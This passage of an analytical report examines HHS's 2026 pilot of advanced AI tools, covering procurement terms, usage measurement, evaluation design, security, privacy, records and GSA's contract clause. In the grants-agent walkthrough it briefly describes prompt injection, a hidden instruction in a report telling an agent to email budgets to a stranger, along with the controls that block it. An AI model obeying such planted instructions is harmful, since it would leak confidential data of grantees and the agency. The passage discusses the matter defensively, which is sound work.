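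A reseller with a dozen employees might not have noticed the request until Tuesday morning. It could have sent a company profile within an hour or two, but it would have had to ask a model maker what unlimited use would cost before it could explain how the fixed price would affect it. The model maker might have been busy with its own reply. If few small firms replied because they lacked time, officials deciding whether to reserve the competition for small businesses could have wrongly concluded that those firms were uninterested or unable to do the work.

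Missing the deadline had limited consequences. Replies were voluntary, companies could skip questions, and the notice did not make a reply a condition of bidding on the formal solicitation that was to follow. A company that missed the deadline lost an early chance to influence the terms, which mattered most to firms that the draft put at a disadvantage. Government Executive reported on the request on June 18, too late for companies that first learned of it there to reply.

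HHS gave no reason for the short deadline. It may have wanted contracts in place before the $1 offers ended in the autumn, or before the federal fiscal year ended on September 30. HHS had done some market research before writing the draft, so it may have wanted only a quick check for serious problems. HigherGov lists the two-day window under "Signs of Shaping". Contractors use "shaping" to describe a supplier's efforts to influence a purchase before the competition starts. The short deadline is weak evidence of shaping, especially because HHS published its draft and asked whether it limited competition.

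The model purchasing rules do not set a minimum response time for market research, and they let agencies choose their own methods. The law firm PilieroMazza warned in 2025 that without good training the slimmer rules could become "a green light for cursory outreach". Allowing two days to respond to a draft this complicated comes close to what the firm feared. A longer deadline alone might not have solved the problem. According to Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025), two GSA officials argued that traditional RFIs bring in inconsistent responses that are hard to process. They encouraged agencies to use standard forms and meetings with industry.

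HHS told companies not to expect feedback on their responses, so it is hard to know what effect they had. The solicitation that Washington Technology described later in June had the same terms on price, access and user numbers as the request. Companies may have found those terms acceptable, or HHS may have kept them despite objections.

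## The solicitation of late June 2026 and what the pilot would measure

HHS invited proposals for the pilot on a Friday in late June 2026, most likely June 26. Washington Technology reported the weekday and the deadline of Thursday, July 2, but not the release date. The previous Friday, June 19, is less likely because it was a federal holiday and Government Executive was still describing a request for comments on June 18.

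If the June 26 date is right, companies had six days, including a weekend, to submit a proposal. On June 8 HHS had asked them what a realistic response time would be, but their answers are not public. Companies that had studied the draft could have started work more than two weeks earlier, so the short deadline was hardest on firms that had missed the draft.

### What changed from the draft

The clearest change is the number of vendors. Nextgov/FCW, reporting on the draft, wrote of "the chosen model", as if HHS would pick one. By late June the department planned to run several pilots in parallel, each with a different vendor and a separate group of up to 1,000 users, and to compare the results before deciding on its larger purchase. HHS may have intended to use several vendors from the start, because an automated summary of the draft on HigherGov already mentions a later agreement with more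 than one vendor.

Washington Technology also reported two requirements that do not appear in accounts of the draft. Vendors had to disclose any gap between their commercial and government products, explain its cause and say when they would close it. The draft already included a table of gaps, so this rule probably tightened an existing requirement. HHS also wanted a common measure of AI use, the AI Consumption Unit. This measure may be new, or summaries of the draft may have left it out. It is unclear whether HHS kept the draft's six-month period, because Washington Technology described the pilot only as short-term.

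Running the pilots side by side makes them easier to compare. Suppose HHS tried one vendor from August to January and another from February to July. The second vendor would probably have newer models by then, and staff who had spent six months with the first product would be better at using AI. The work would differ too, because much of what a grants office does follows the federal budget year. Parallel pilots avoid these problems, but HHS would have to pay for, approve and support several products at once. With three vendors, it would have up to 3,000 users, or about 4 percent of its staff, before using any option to expand.

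### The reports HHS wanted

HHS wanted each vendor to supply reports as well as software. Most public information about these reports comes from automated summaries of the June 8 draft, so HHS may have changed some of them in the solicitation. The contract-listing site that presented the access bundle as a separate "subcontract" also presented several of the reports that way, but the bundle and the reports are all parts of the one planned pilot.

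**Usage and adoption reports** would help HHS decide how much AI to buy. If 850 of 1,000 users were active in the first month and 400 in the sixth, a license for all 75,000 employees would look wasteful, and it might make more sense for each division to order what it needed. Usage totals could be misleading, because fifty employees who run automated scripts could account for most of the tokens while hundreds of others save an hour a week with a few short questions. HHS would need figures for each user and each feature to detect this difference.

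The **Commercial Parity Matrix** would list features that a vendor's commercial customers have and its government customers lack. Government versions often lag because they run on separate, more tightly controlled systems and new features may need a security review. An entry might show that an agent went on sale to businesses in March, that the government version lacks it because one component is awaiting review, and that the vendor expects to add it in September.

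What HHS can do about each gap depends on its cause. If the vendor has put its engineers on other work, HHS could write a delivery date into the next contract. If the delay is in the government's review, a stricter contract would not help, and HHS would do better to speed up the review or plan without the feature. Vendors have an incentive to blame the government, but HHS could check at least the dates against the vendors' public release announcements.

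The **Feature, Customization, and Security Matrix** would show how ready each feature is for use across the department. HHS could use it to decide what to switch on first and where to spend money on integration. According to another entry on the listing site, *AI Compliance & Regulatory Support (HIPAA, Section 508, BAA)* (2026), vendors would also have to clarify two legal points: whether people with disabilities can use the tools, and whether the vendor offers a business associate agreement, a contract under the health privacy law HIPAA that covers a company's handling of patient information. Because a feature's readiness depends on the kind of data involved, the matrix would need separate entries for different kinds of data.

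HHS also wanted a plan for adopting new releases, the **Release Alignment and Rapid Implementation Roadmap**. *AI Release Management & Rollback Planning* (2026) lists advance notice, release notes, security assessments and rollback (returning to the previous version if a new one causes trouble). The roadmap would help HHS decide how to approve new models once thousands of employees depend on AI.

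Security assessments may conflict with commercial parity. If HHS takes three weeks to assess a new model, its staff will get it three weeks after commercial customers do, unless the vendor provides it before launch. Vendors may be reluctant to do that because they guard their launch plans. HHS could reduce the delay by briefly checking new models in approved products and saving the full assessment for features that access new data or take new kinds of action. It would also need the vendor to promise to keep the old model running for a while so that HHS could roll back to it.

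Finally, each vendor would write a report on whether department-wide use is feasible. According to *Final Feasibility & Acquisition Recommendations Report* (2026), it would cover adoption and recommend how to buy AI for the whole department. According to HigherGov's summary, the recommendations would concern a blanket purchase agreement with several vendors and orders under an enterprise license agreement. Each vendor would therefore be advising HHS on a purchase in which it had a financial interest.

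### The AI Consumption Unit

Washington Technology describes the AI Consumption Unit as part of a "vendor-agnostic" way to measure and compare use. No public account defines the unit, and HHS seems to have expected the pilot to produce a definition.

HHS needs a common unit because vendors count use differently. One company's software may split a page into 600 tokens and another's into 750. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning can greatly increase the count. Vendors commonly charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and some sell credits or messages instead of tokens. Because the pilot's price is fixed, HHS could not estimate use from its bill either. HHS will need to understand its use better if it moves to contracts that charge by consumption. According to Alder, OpenAI has announced such a move for its government customers.

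One possible unit is a weighted count of tokens. HHS might count each token a model reads as 1 and each token it writes as 5, to reflect the difference in cost. A job that reads 12,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would then come to 17,000. If the vendor's software splits text into 25 percent more tokens than a chosen standard, HHS would divide by 1.25 to get 13,600. The choice of weights could favor some models over others. A high weight for written tokens would make a model that reasons at length look expensive, even if its answers are better.

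A measure of use is not enough to choose a vendor, as an invented example shows. Two vendors' agents each check the same 200 grant reports against their budgets. For simplicity, each vendor charges one price for all tokens.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B | Better result |
|---|---:|---:|:---:|
| Tokens used | 12 million | 20 million | A |
| Price per million tokens | $4 | $2 | B |
| Total cost | $48 | $40 | B |
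| Reports checked correctly | 190 | 150 | A |
| Cost per correct report | $0.25 | $0.27 | A |

Vendor A uses fewer tokens, but Vendor B costs less because it charges half as much per token. However, Vendor A costs less per correctly checked report because it makes fewer mistakes.

Staff time matters far more than any of these differences. If an analyst who costs HHS $60 an hour needs six minutes to redo each report that the agent got wrong, the corrections cost $60 with Vendor A and $300 with Vendor B, bringing the totals to $108 and $340. This assumes that the analyst already knows which reports are wrong. Checking all 200 by hand to find out would cost $1,200, the same as doing the job without AI.

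A consumption unit could still be useful. If HHS knew that a typical grants analyst used 300 units a month, it could estimate a budget for the whole grants staff and ask every vendor for a price on the same amount. But vendors would benefit from a definition that made their own products look economical. If three pilot vendors each developed a method, HHS could end up with three different units, and it would have to choose one itself or ask someone with no product to sell to choose.

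### Can power users predict what other staff will do?

The pilot would study power users, while the later purchase might cover all employees. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 1,000 pilot users average 100 units a month. If HHS assumed the same for all 75,000 employees, it would plan for 7.5 million units a month. But if the other 74,000 averaged only ten units each, actual use would be 840,000 units, about a ninth of what HHS had planned for.

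How HHS selects users could also distort the comparison between vendors. Employees have had ChatGPT without interruption since September 2025 but lost Claude for about five weeks in 2026. If HHS picked the people who use its existing chatbots most, many would have habits and saved prompts built around ChatGPT. OpenAI's product might then do well partly because it was familiar. Public accounts describe the users as "authorized" but do not explain how HHS would choose them.

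HHS does not need a typical group of users for everything it wants to learn. Heavy users are more likely to find a broken connection, a missing permission or a useful new task within six months. They could also teach colleagues what they learn, as HHS's AI strategy proposed. HHS could use their consumption as a rough upper limit for planning, but not as an average.

This defense is weaker for guardrails, because a new user may miss a mistake that an experienced user might notice, such as an agent opening the wrong folder. HHS could use part of the option for 10,000 users to add people with ordinary jobs and little interest in AI. Even a few hundred of them would show whether the controls work for less experienced staff and how much they use the tools after the first weeks.

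### Does free use reveal real demand?

Unlimited access lets HHS see demand that a cap would suppress, but not which uses it would pay for if each one added to the bill. An employee might ask the most expensive reasoning model to shorten an email, or run an agent five times to see which answer reads best. These uses may have some value, but perhaps not enough to justify their cost.

Employees, however, would not pay for AI themselves under any of these contracts. If HHS later bought AI by consumption, the department or its divisions would pay the bill, and managers would decide what to limit. Records from an unlimited pilot would help them decide. For example, if 1,000 users consumed 4 billion tokens in a month, HHS could calculate that the same use would cost $20,000 at $5 per million tokens and $8,000 at $2. With a record of the tasks, it could also estimate the savings from sending simple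 ones to a cheaper model.

These calculations cannot show how people would behave under a budget. Some managers might ban agents after one large bill, while others might pay for heavy use because it clears a backlog. If HHS extended the pilot, it could test this by giving half the users unlimited access for the last three months and the rest a monthly budget, then seeing which tasks the second group dropped. The optional pools of cheaper AI that Govly found in the draft might help with such a test, although nothing public suggests that HHS planned one.

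### Vendors that advise on the next purchase

A vendor in the pilot would recommend how HHS should buy AI for the whole department, and could then compete for that contract. It could favor its own product without writing anything false. For example, a company with a strong coding agent might present coding agents as essential, and one with a large sales force might recommend a single license for all staff. A vendor that helped define the consumption unit could influence how HHS compares later bids.

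Federal purchasing rules, in Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, have long treated this as a possible organizational conflict of interest, meaning that a company's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. In general, a contractor that prepares the description of work for a competition, or supplies material that leads directly to it, may not then provide the service. Exceptions include cases in which more than one contractor helped prepare the description. Companies may also supply information about their own products when the government asks for it. The government has been rewriting the regulation, so the wording that applies to HHS's later competition may differ.

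Under those long-standing terms, usage reports and tables of product features would probably cause little trouble, because they describe what the vendor sells. The recommendations on how to buy are more likely to cause trouble, especially if HHS copies them into a solicitation. The decision to use several vendors may bring the work within the exception, and it would let HHS see where one company's advice conflicts with another's. But all of the vendors might recommend a large purchase, and none has much reason to suggest that HHS wait a year or give advanced tools to only 5,000 people.

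Firms outside the pilot have a different complaint, which is that pilot vendors would learn which tasks HHS staff do most and where the department's systems cause difficulty, and could use that knowledge in their bids. Agencies do not normally have to offset every advantage a company gains from earlier work, but HHS could reduce this one at little expense by giving all bidders the same summary of usage, with confidential details removed. It could also have its own staff write the requirements and treat the vendors' reports as advice from interested parties.

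### What a fair comparison would need

HHS planned to compare results across vendors, but public accounts of the draft and the solicitation give little detail about how. To attribute a difference in results to the products, HHS would need to rule out differences in the users and their work. If most of one vendor's users were programmers at the NIH and most of another's were grants staff, the first group would almost certainly use coding tools more, whichever product was better.

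Random assignment is the simplest way to get similar groups. HHS could invite volunteers, sort them by division and type of job, and randomly assign the people in each category to a vendor. The public accounts mention separate groups of users but not random assignment or any other way of matching them.

The groups would also need some shared tasks. Staff could spend most of their time on their own work, which would show how they use the tools in practice. They could then all complete the same short set of exercises, such as finding five planted errors in a made-up grant budget. Washington Technology reported that HHS wanted to learn which workflows the tools affect, but did not mention shared tasks.

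A thousand users per vendor would be plenty for such a test. If 200 employees in each group tried one exercise and about 70 percent succeeded, the margin of error for the difference between two vendors would be roughly 9 percentage points. With all 1,000 it would be about 4 points. But a group of 1,000 spread evenly over thirteen divisions would have only 77 people in each, which would raise the margin within a division to about 14 points. HHS could therefore learn which product did better overall but not which was better for the FDA.

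To measure quality, HHS would need graders who know the correct answers and, ideally, don't know which product produced the work. The draft's closest equivalent appears to be a system for recording problems. *AI Safety & Incident Monitoring* (2026) lists harmful outputs, bias, safety issues, security incidents and defective features. Such a log is valuable, but it would not include mistaken summaries that nobody notices. A vendor whose users report problems carefully could also look worse than one whose users ignore them.

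To judge the benefits of the advanced tools, HHS would also need to know how long tasks take without them and how often staff get those tasks right. None of the public accounts mentions such a baseline. Nextgov/FCW reported that HHS wanted to find "baseline power-user AI usage", but this means the amount of AI that power users normally consume. In the commentary *The federal government has a major blind spot*, Hart (2026) says this gap is common in government and blames decades of design flaws for agencies' difficulty in measuring what their major initiatives achieve.

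Since every HHS employee already has a general chatbot, the most useful comparison group would keep that chatbot and do the same exercises as the pilot users. This would show what the advanced features add, which is what HHS would be paying for. If more people volunteered than the pilot could take, HHS could choose participants by lottery and use the remaining volunteers as the comparison group at little extra cost. HHS would have to set this up before the pilot began, because it would be hard to work out how long the same tasks used to take once power users had changed how they work.

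## What department-wide use would require

Even if the pilot's results were excellent, HHS would have to do more than buy 75,000 licenses. In its June draft, the department listed security, privacy, records, accessibility and authorization as work it might have to finish before wider use. Each has its own rules, and the White House has added more for AI. HHS can satisfy many of these rules once for the whole department if a chatbot only answers questions, but it must revisit some of them whenever an agent gains access to another database or permission to take another kind of action.

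### Security and authorization

Cloud AI normally goes through two reviews. FedRAMP assesses the vendor's service for the whole government. Each agency then issues its own **authorization to operate** (ATO), in which a senior official accepts the risk of using a system for particular work and data.

On the traditional FedRAMP route, an assessor checks the service against the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog of security controls, such as those for encryption, access rights and responses to break-ins. The level (low, moderate or high) depends on how much harm a breach or failure could cause. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence from the vendor's systems. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reports that FedRAMP finalized its rules in June 2026. In November, the AI search company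 Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at Class C, the class closest to the old moderate level, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). The faster route was therefore open by autumn, but few AI products had completed it at the level much of HHS's work would need.

FedRAMP reviews the security of a service, not how a model will behave. A vendor can protect its servers well and still sell an agent that opens the wrong file. In August 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this was only weeks after one of the models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP's assessors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they evaluate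 pay them, as Dudley (2026) reported in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*. Both points make the agency's own review more important.

According to HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the department uses the authorization to operate (ATO) process to meet the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and apply NIST's controls. HHS promised to speed up the process for AI products. For a chatbot, reviewers mainly need to know who can log in, where the text goes and how long the vendor keeps it. For an agent that queries the grants database, they also need to examine the connection, the account the agent uses and the damage it could do with that account. The database has its own ATO, and its owner would have to agree to the connection.

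The security work therefore depends more on the number of connections than on the number of users. HHS might add 9,000 people to an approved chatbot without another full review, but one new connector for ten people could require weeks of work. The Technology Modernization Fund (2026), which pays for upgrades to agencies' technology, warned in July that federal workflow, case-management and payment systems often cannot handle agents safely. It offered to fund pilots that use synthetic data, or real data in an isolated environment. HHS could use the same approach to test agents on realistic files before approving them for live systems.

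### Privacy

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records about citizens and permanent residents that an agency retrieves by name or another personal identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing each system of such records. It generally cannot disclose a record without the person's consent, with exceptions that include one for employees who need the record to do their jobs. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment for many systems that handle information about the public.

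The main privacy question with a chatbot is what an employee types or uploads, but an agent can also search for information on its own. If it can search grant applications, progress reports and payment files, it could assemble a profile of a named scientist in a minute. If HHS kept these profiles and looked them up by name, it might create a new system of records that needs its own notice. An agent using a shared account that has broad access could also let employees see files they have no right to open. HHS can prevent this by limiting the agent to the access rights of the person running it.

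HIPAA applies to health plans, most health care providers and companies that handle patient information for them. Within HHS, it covers Medicare, which CMS runs, and the Indian Health Service. It generally doesn't cover FDA reviewers or CDC staff who track outbreaks, although other confidentiality rules do. The NIH Clinical Center treats research patients without charging them or their insurers, and NIH regards it as outside HIPAA, so the Privacy Act is the main protection for its records. HHS therefore cannot assume that one rule for health data will fit every division.

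Any part of HHS that HIPAA covers must have a business associate agreement with an AI vendor before giving it patient information. The agreement limits how the vendor may use the information, requires safeguards and reports of breaches, and requires the vendor to hold its subcontractors to the same limits. This is fairly simple for a chatbot that one company runs, but an agent may send part of a patient's file to another company's search service or code-running tool, and agreements have to cover every company that handles the information.

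HIPAA also generally limits the use of health information to the minimum necessary for a task. A CMS analyst who asks a chatbot about a billing pattern might upload 10 claims. An agent with access to the claims database could read 10,000 to answer the same question, unless HHS limits what each query can return.

### Records

Under the Federal Records Act, agencies must document their decisions and activities and cannot destroy records without an approved schedule. The National Archives, which oversees these duties, explained how they apply to AI in its August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Using AI does not in itself create a record. A prompt or answer probably becomes one if an agency saves it in its own systems and uses it for official business. Research answers that an employee never uses are probably not records, even if they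 stay in the employee's chat history at the vendor.

The rules for keeping AI records are fairly light. An agency can delete a record it needs for less than 180 days once the record is no longer useful, unless it has legal or financial value. The agency can also delete an intermediate version once the next one exists. It must keep a final report as long as any other report of its kind, even if AI helped write it.

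The National Archives based its guidance on five common uses that resemble a chatbot's work: research, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revisions. The guidance did not discuss agents that update databases or send messages, although its tests still apply to such agents. They are likely to create more records than chatbots because they often save their work directly in agency systems, where colleagues then rely on it.

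HHS would have to decide which logs to copy into its own systems before staff start using agents for decisions that others may challenge. According to the guidance, a log that is only stored in an AI system is not a record, but it becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. If a grantee disputed a finding a year later and HHS had to show which budget the agent read, that evidence would be gone if the vendor had deleted the log after 30 days.

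### Accessibility

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that is accessible to people with disabilities, with some exceptions. For example, an employee should be able to operate a chatbot with a keyboard alone or hear its answers through a screen reader. Vendors usually document how far a product meets the Section 508 standards, and the agency can check by testing it.

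An agent is harder to make accessible because it works for several minutes and may stop to ask for approval. If a screen reader does not announce the request, a blind analyst may not know that the agent is waiting. The analyst's approval has little value as a check if the analyst cannot easily inspect the action. The files an agent produces also need to be accessible. If it makes 200 charts without text descriptions, someone has to add the descriptions before HHS publishes the charts.

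### Who approves a use of AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the main government-wide rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB does not appear to have amended it in 2026. The rules apply to each use of AI, so approving a product does not determine whether staff may use it for a particular decision.

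OMB told agencies to let trained, accountable officials accept the risk of a use "at the lowest appropriate level". The head of a grants office, for instance, might accept the risk of an agent that compares budgets with reports. That approval is separate from the ATO, and neither replaces the other. At HHS, the AI Governance Board oversees major decisions. When a high-impact use does not meet the rules, the chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver, pause the use or stop it.

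AI is **high-impact** when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes food safety mechanisms, patient diagnosis, the allocation of care in public insurance, and fraud detection in government services, all of which are part of HHS's work. An official can decide that a listed use does not meet the definition, but must give the chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency must publish a summary.

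OMB specifies that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so requiring a person to approve its output does not automatically take a use out of that category. It is harder to determine when AI output becomes a "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies have some room to interpret this. For example, OMB lists pre-employment screening as a high-impact use, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office said that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

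For high-impact uses, OMB requires agencies to:

- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- assess its benefits, data, costs and effects on people, with a review by someone who did not develop it;
- monitor it for errors and harm after deployment;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
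- take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

An agency that cannot inspect a commercial model may test it by sending it questions and examining the answers. It must also reassess a use of AI after a significant modification. A new model could count as such a modification, and the reassessment would add to any delay from security assessments.

HHS promised that its divisions would apply these safeguards by April 3, 2026, and would stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. That deadline passed two months before the department asked vendors about the pilot.

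Pilots are exempt from the full set of safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable and, where possible, let people who may interact with the AI opt out. A trial with 1,000 users for six months could plausibly qualify, but one with 10,000 users for a year would be hard to call "limited". The exemption is also written for "a proposed AI use case", while HHS planned to give staff general tools and see how they used them. One employee might shorten emails while another used the same agent to recommend which insurance claims to deny. A single certification for the whole pilot would be a poor way to oversee such different uses.

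The exemption would end with the pilot. HHS would then have to find the high-impact uses among everything its power users had tried, and either bring them up to the full standard or stop them. This would be much easier if the department kept records of tasks as well as tokens.

### The grants analyst's agent, step by step

The hypothetical grants analyst described earlier must compare 200 progress reports with their budgets. Suppose the agent flags 18 projects, and the analyst wants it to write to those grantees for an explanation. HHS has not published rules for such a task, but the table shows one sensible way they could fit together.

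| Step | Agent's permission | What the log records | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the files | Read-only access to one folder | Files opened and files skipped | Analyst chooses the folder |
| Query the database | Read-only, within the analyst's own rights | Each query and its result | Database owner approves the connection beforehand |
| Draft the letters | Can save only to a drafts folder | Sources for each figure | Analyst checks each letter against the file |
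| Send the letters | Can send only after approval | Final text, time and approver | Authorized official approves each letter |

**Reading the files** requires an authorization to operate (ATO) that covers unpublished research and salary details, which HHS may have to protect even though they are not health records. The greatest danger at this step is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a report, such as one to email all 200 budgets to a stranger. If HHS blocks the agent's email and web connectors while it reads, the agent may still try to follow the instruction, but it cannot send the files.

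Querying the database is safer if the agent searches by award number. The analyst does not need to search for everything HHS holds about a named scientist for this task, and a rule blocking such searches would also reduce the Privacy Act risk.

**When the agent drafts the letters**, its errors could start to affect people outside the department. The analyst should open the budget and the report for each of the 18 projects, because a well-written letter can still contain a wrong figure. A table of findings that the analyst saves in the grants system and relies on is probably a federal record, but an unused draft probably is not.

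**Sending a letter** changes something outside the department. A request for an explanation probably would not make the agent's work high-impact, because the grantee can answer before HHS decides anything. A letter suspending payments might, if the agent's comparison were the main reason for it. HHS would then need all the safeguards, including a way for the grantee to get human review. It would keep the letter as long as one an employee wrote alone, and send it in a format that screen readers can read.

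The table requires human approval only where it matters most. The agent takes five steps per report, about 1,000 in all. Approving every step at 30 seconds each would take the analyst more than eight hours, a large part of the twenty that the job took with a chatbot. The analyst would also probably stop reading the requests carefully. Reviewing eighteen letters at ten minutes each takes three hours, and each review can prevent a specific mistake.

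Even a well-placed review requires staff. In October 2026, an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). HHS has lost about a fifth of its civilian workforce since late 2024 and could face the same difficulty. If it treats the analyst's saved hours as a reason to cut posts, it may lose the people who were supposed to check the agent.

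### Controls an administrator can set

The settings in the example are among several that HHS could apply across the department. **Permissions** determine which files an agent can open and whether it can change them. **Connectors** link the agent to other software, and an administrator can allow a few and block the rest. **Approval rules** make the agent pause before chosen actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

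**Spending limits** cap the tokens or money a job can use. They would be useful even in a fixed-price pilot. The analyst's job needs about 12 million tokens, so a limit of 20 million would let it finish but stop an agent stuck in a loop. If HHS later pays by consumption, the same limit would also cap the job's cost.

Logs let HHS reconstruct what an agent did, but a log that copies every document becomes another store of confidential data. HHS could record file names and actions for all jobs, keep the full text only for jobs that lead to official decisions, and restrict who can read it.

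The National Archives (2025) set stricter rules. It barred staff from putting sensitive data into its approved AI assistant and required human review of every output. These rules are easy to understand and suit a chatbot. At HHS, the ban on sensitive data would exclude much of the work the department wants advanced tools for, and it is hard to see how staff could review everything an agent produces while working on a task.

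NIST has begun to adapt its standard security controls to AI. Its 2025 proposal included separate controls for single agents and for groups of agents. HHS said it would incorporate NIST's AI-related controls as it revised its technology policies, which would give its divisions a common starting point. Each division would still have to decide which actions need approval, because a mistake in a letter to a grantee carries a different risk from a mistake in a patient's record.

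### GSA's contract clause

HHS can control its own settings, but it needs a contract to control what a vendor does with HHS data. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) includes a draft clause on protecting government data in large language models. GSA published it on June 17, nine days after HHS posted its request for information, and took comments until August 3.

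According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the draft barred vendors from using government data to train or improve their models and required them to process it without letting their staff read it. Vendors had to let agencies export their data in open formats, which would have helped the HHS employees who lost their chats in March. They also had to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, which would fit poorly with HHS's wish for new models on release day. Models could not refuse requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, a requirement that touches on the same question as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

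Companies objected mainly that GSA had put duties on the wrong firms. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, said it could not take responsibility for models it did not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that developers of freely downloadable models might never see government data, so they could not meet the requirements and agencies would lose access to their models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports these objections and a complaint from a coalition of contractors that its members could not stop commercial providers from reviewing content or make them disclose a model's intermediate steps. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed some of GSA's revisions but asked for a phased timetable and clearer limits on the clause's scope.

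The objections about responsibility are partly right, since a duty protects nobody if the company cannot carry it out. But an agency also needs one company to be responsible for the whole product. If an agent leaks a file through a subcontractor's search tool, HHS should not have to work out which of four firms to pursue.

At the end of September, GSA issued a revised clause without waiting for a formal rule. It used a class deviation, an approved departure from its regulations that covers a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it took effect on October 19, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. Palantir got less of what it wanted, because the main contractor remains responsible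 for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. GSA also removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", which many commenters had found unworkable.

Supporters value the clause mainly for its protection of data. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement on the drafts and a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, praised its clearer treatment of information about how the government uses AI. Such information could matter a great deal at HHS. If FDA reviewers suddenly asked dozens of questions about liver damage from one company's drug, the pattern could be valuable to investors even if they never saw the questions. Anex-Ries and Tillipman still had reservations. Corynne McSherry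 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that officials could interpret in very different ways.

The clause expressly covers agentic systems, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and give notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, one of the contracts HHS had named as a possible route for the pilot. A pilot contract from the summer would have predated the clause, though a contracting officer could add it later. HHS would be more likely to encounter it in a new department-wide purchase through GSA.

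The final clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. HHS could use that power to stop a malfunctioning agent quickly, but employees could lose a tool overnight, as they did with Claude.

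## After the July deadline: new prices, an award without competition and a planned larger contract

Proposals for the pilot were due on July 2, 2026. As of early December, no public notice lists a winning vendor, a start date or a price. Searches for the notice number and the pilot's name return only the June documents and coverage of them, the latest being Washington Technology's report on the solicitation. HHS may have signed contracts without announcing them, may still be choosing, or may have dropped the plan.

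The silence is weak evidence for any of these. HHS sometimes announces awards late. Its *Sole Source Award Notice for Task Order to Bryce Space and Technology* (2026) appeared on April 28, about four weeks after it placed the $944,576 order. A four-week delay would not explain five months without news, but agencies don't have to announce every order they place under an existing contract, and the pilot may have been such an order. The "Q" in the June notice's number is the government's code for a request for quotations, a common way to buy from GSA's schedule of pre-negotiated contracts. But HHS may have used a different number for the final solicitation.

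If HHS made an award, the six-month base period began on that date, not when employees first logged in, according to an automated summary of HHS's draft. For example, if HHS signed on September 30, the last day of the fiscal year, and needed six weeks to approve the software and set up accounts, employees would have about four and a half months with the tools before the base period ended in March 2027.

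### What replaced the $1 offers

While the pilot was out of public view, the prices of the department's existing chatbots changed. The OneGov deals that had made them almost free were due to expire on September 30, and GSA replaced or extended them one at a time.

OpenAI was the first to change its pricing. On September 10, Robles (2026) reported in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* that the company was replacing its flat fee with charges based on use. A week later, Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that Anthropic's old offer would last through October. GSA announced Anthropic's new terms on October 27, four days before that extension ran out, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

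| Vendor | Earlier offer | Terms reported in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Discounted charges based on use, until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, extended to October 31 | 40 percent off token charges, with no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, until November 15 | No new terms announced by October 27 |

Alder describes Anthropic's first offer as $1 a year for an agency, while Will and FedScoop both call it $1 per user. For HHS, the total would be $1 by Alder's account and about $75,000 by the other, and neither amount would have made a manager think hard about who needed a license.

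GSA's figures give a rough idea of the size of the discounts. According to Will, the agency credits AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings and says the tools cover about 3.5 million federal employees, which comes to $400 each. If GSA measured savings against commercial list prices, agencies actually saved less, because few would have bought a license for everyone at full price. Even so, $400 for each of the department's 75,000 employees would be $30 million, which suggests that the old price was a poor guide to what the service costs.

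GSA favors charges based on use because they rise and fall with demand. An office that rarely uses Claude pays little, and HHS can stop buying at any time because there is no minimum purchase. But nobody knows the bill in advance. According to FedScoop, the research firm Gartner warned that vendors reveal too little about how they count and bill tokens for customers to predict their costs. HHS wanted to study power users, and Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, said that "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs".

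### A budget for 1,000 users

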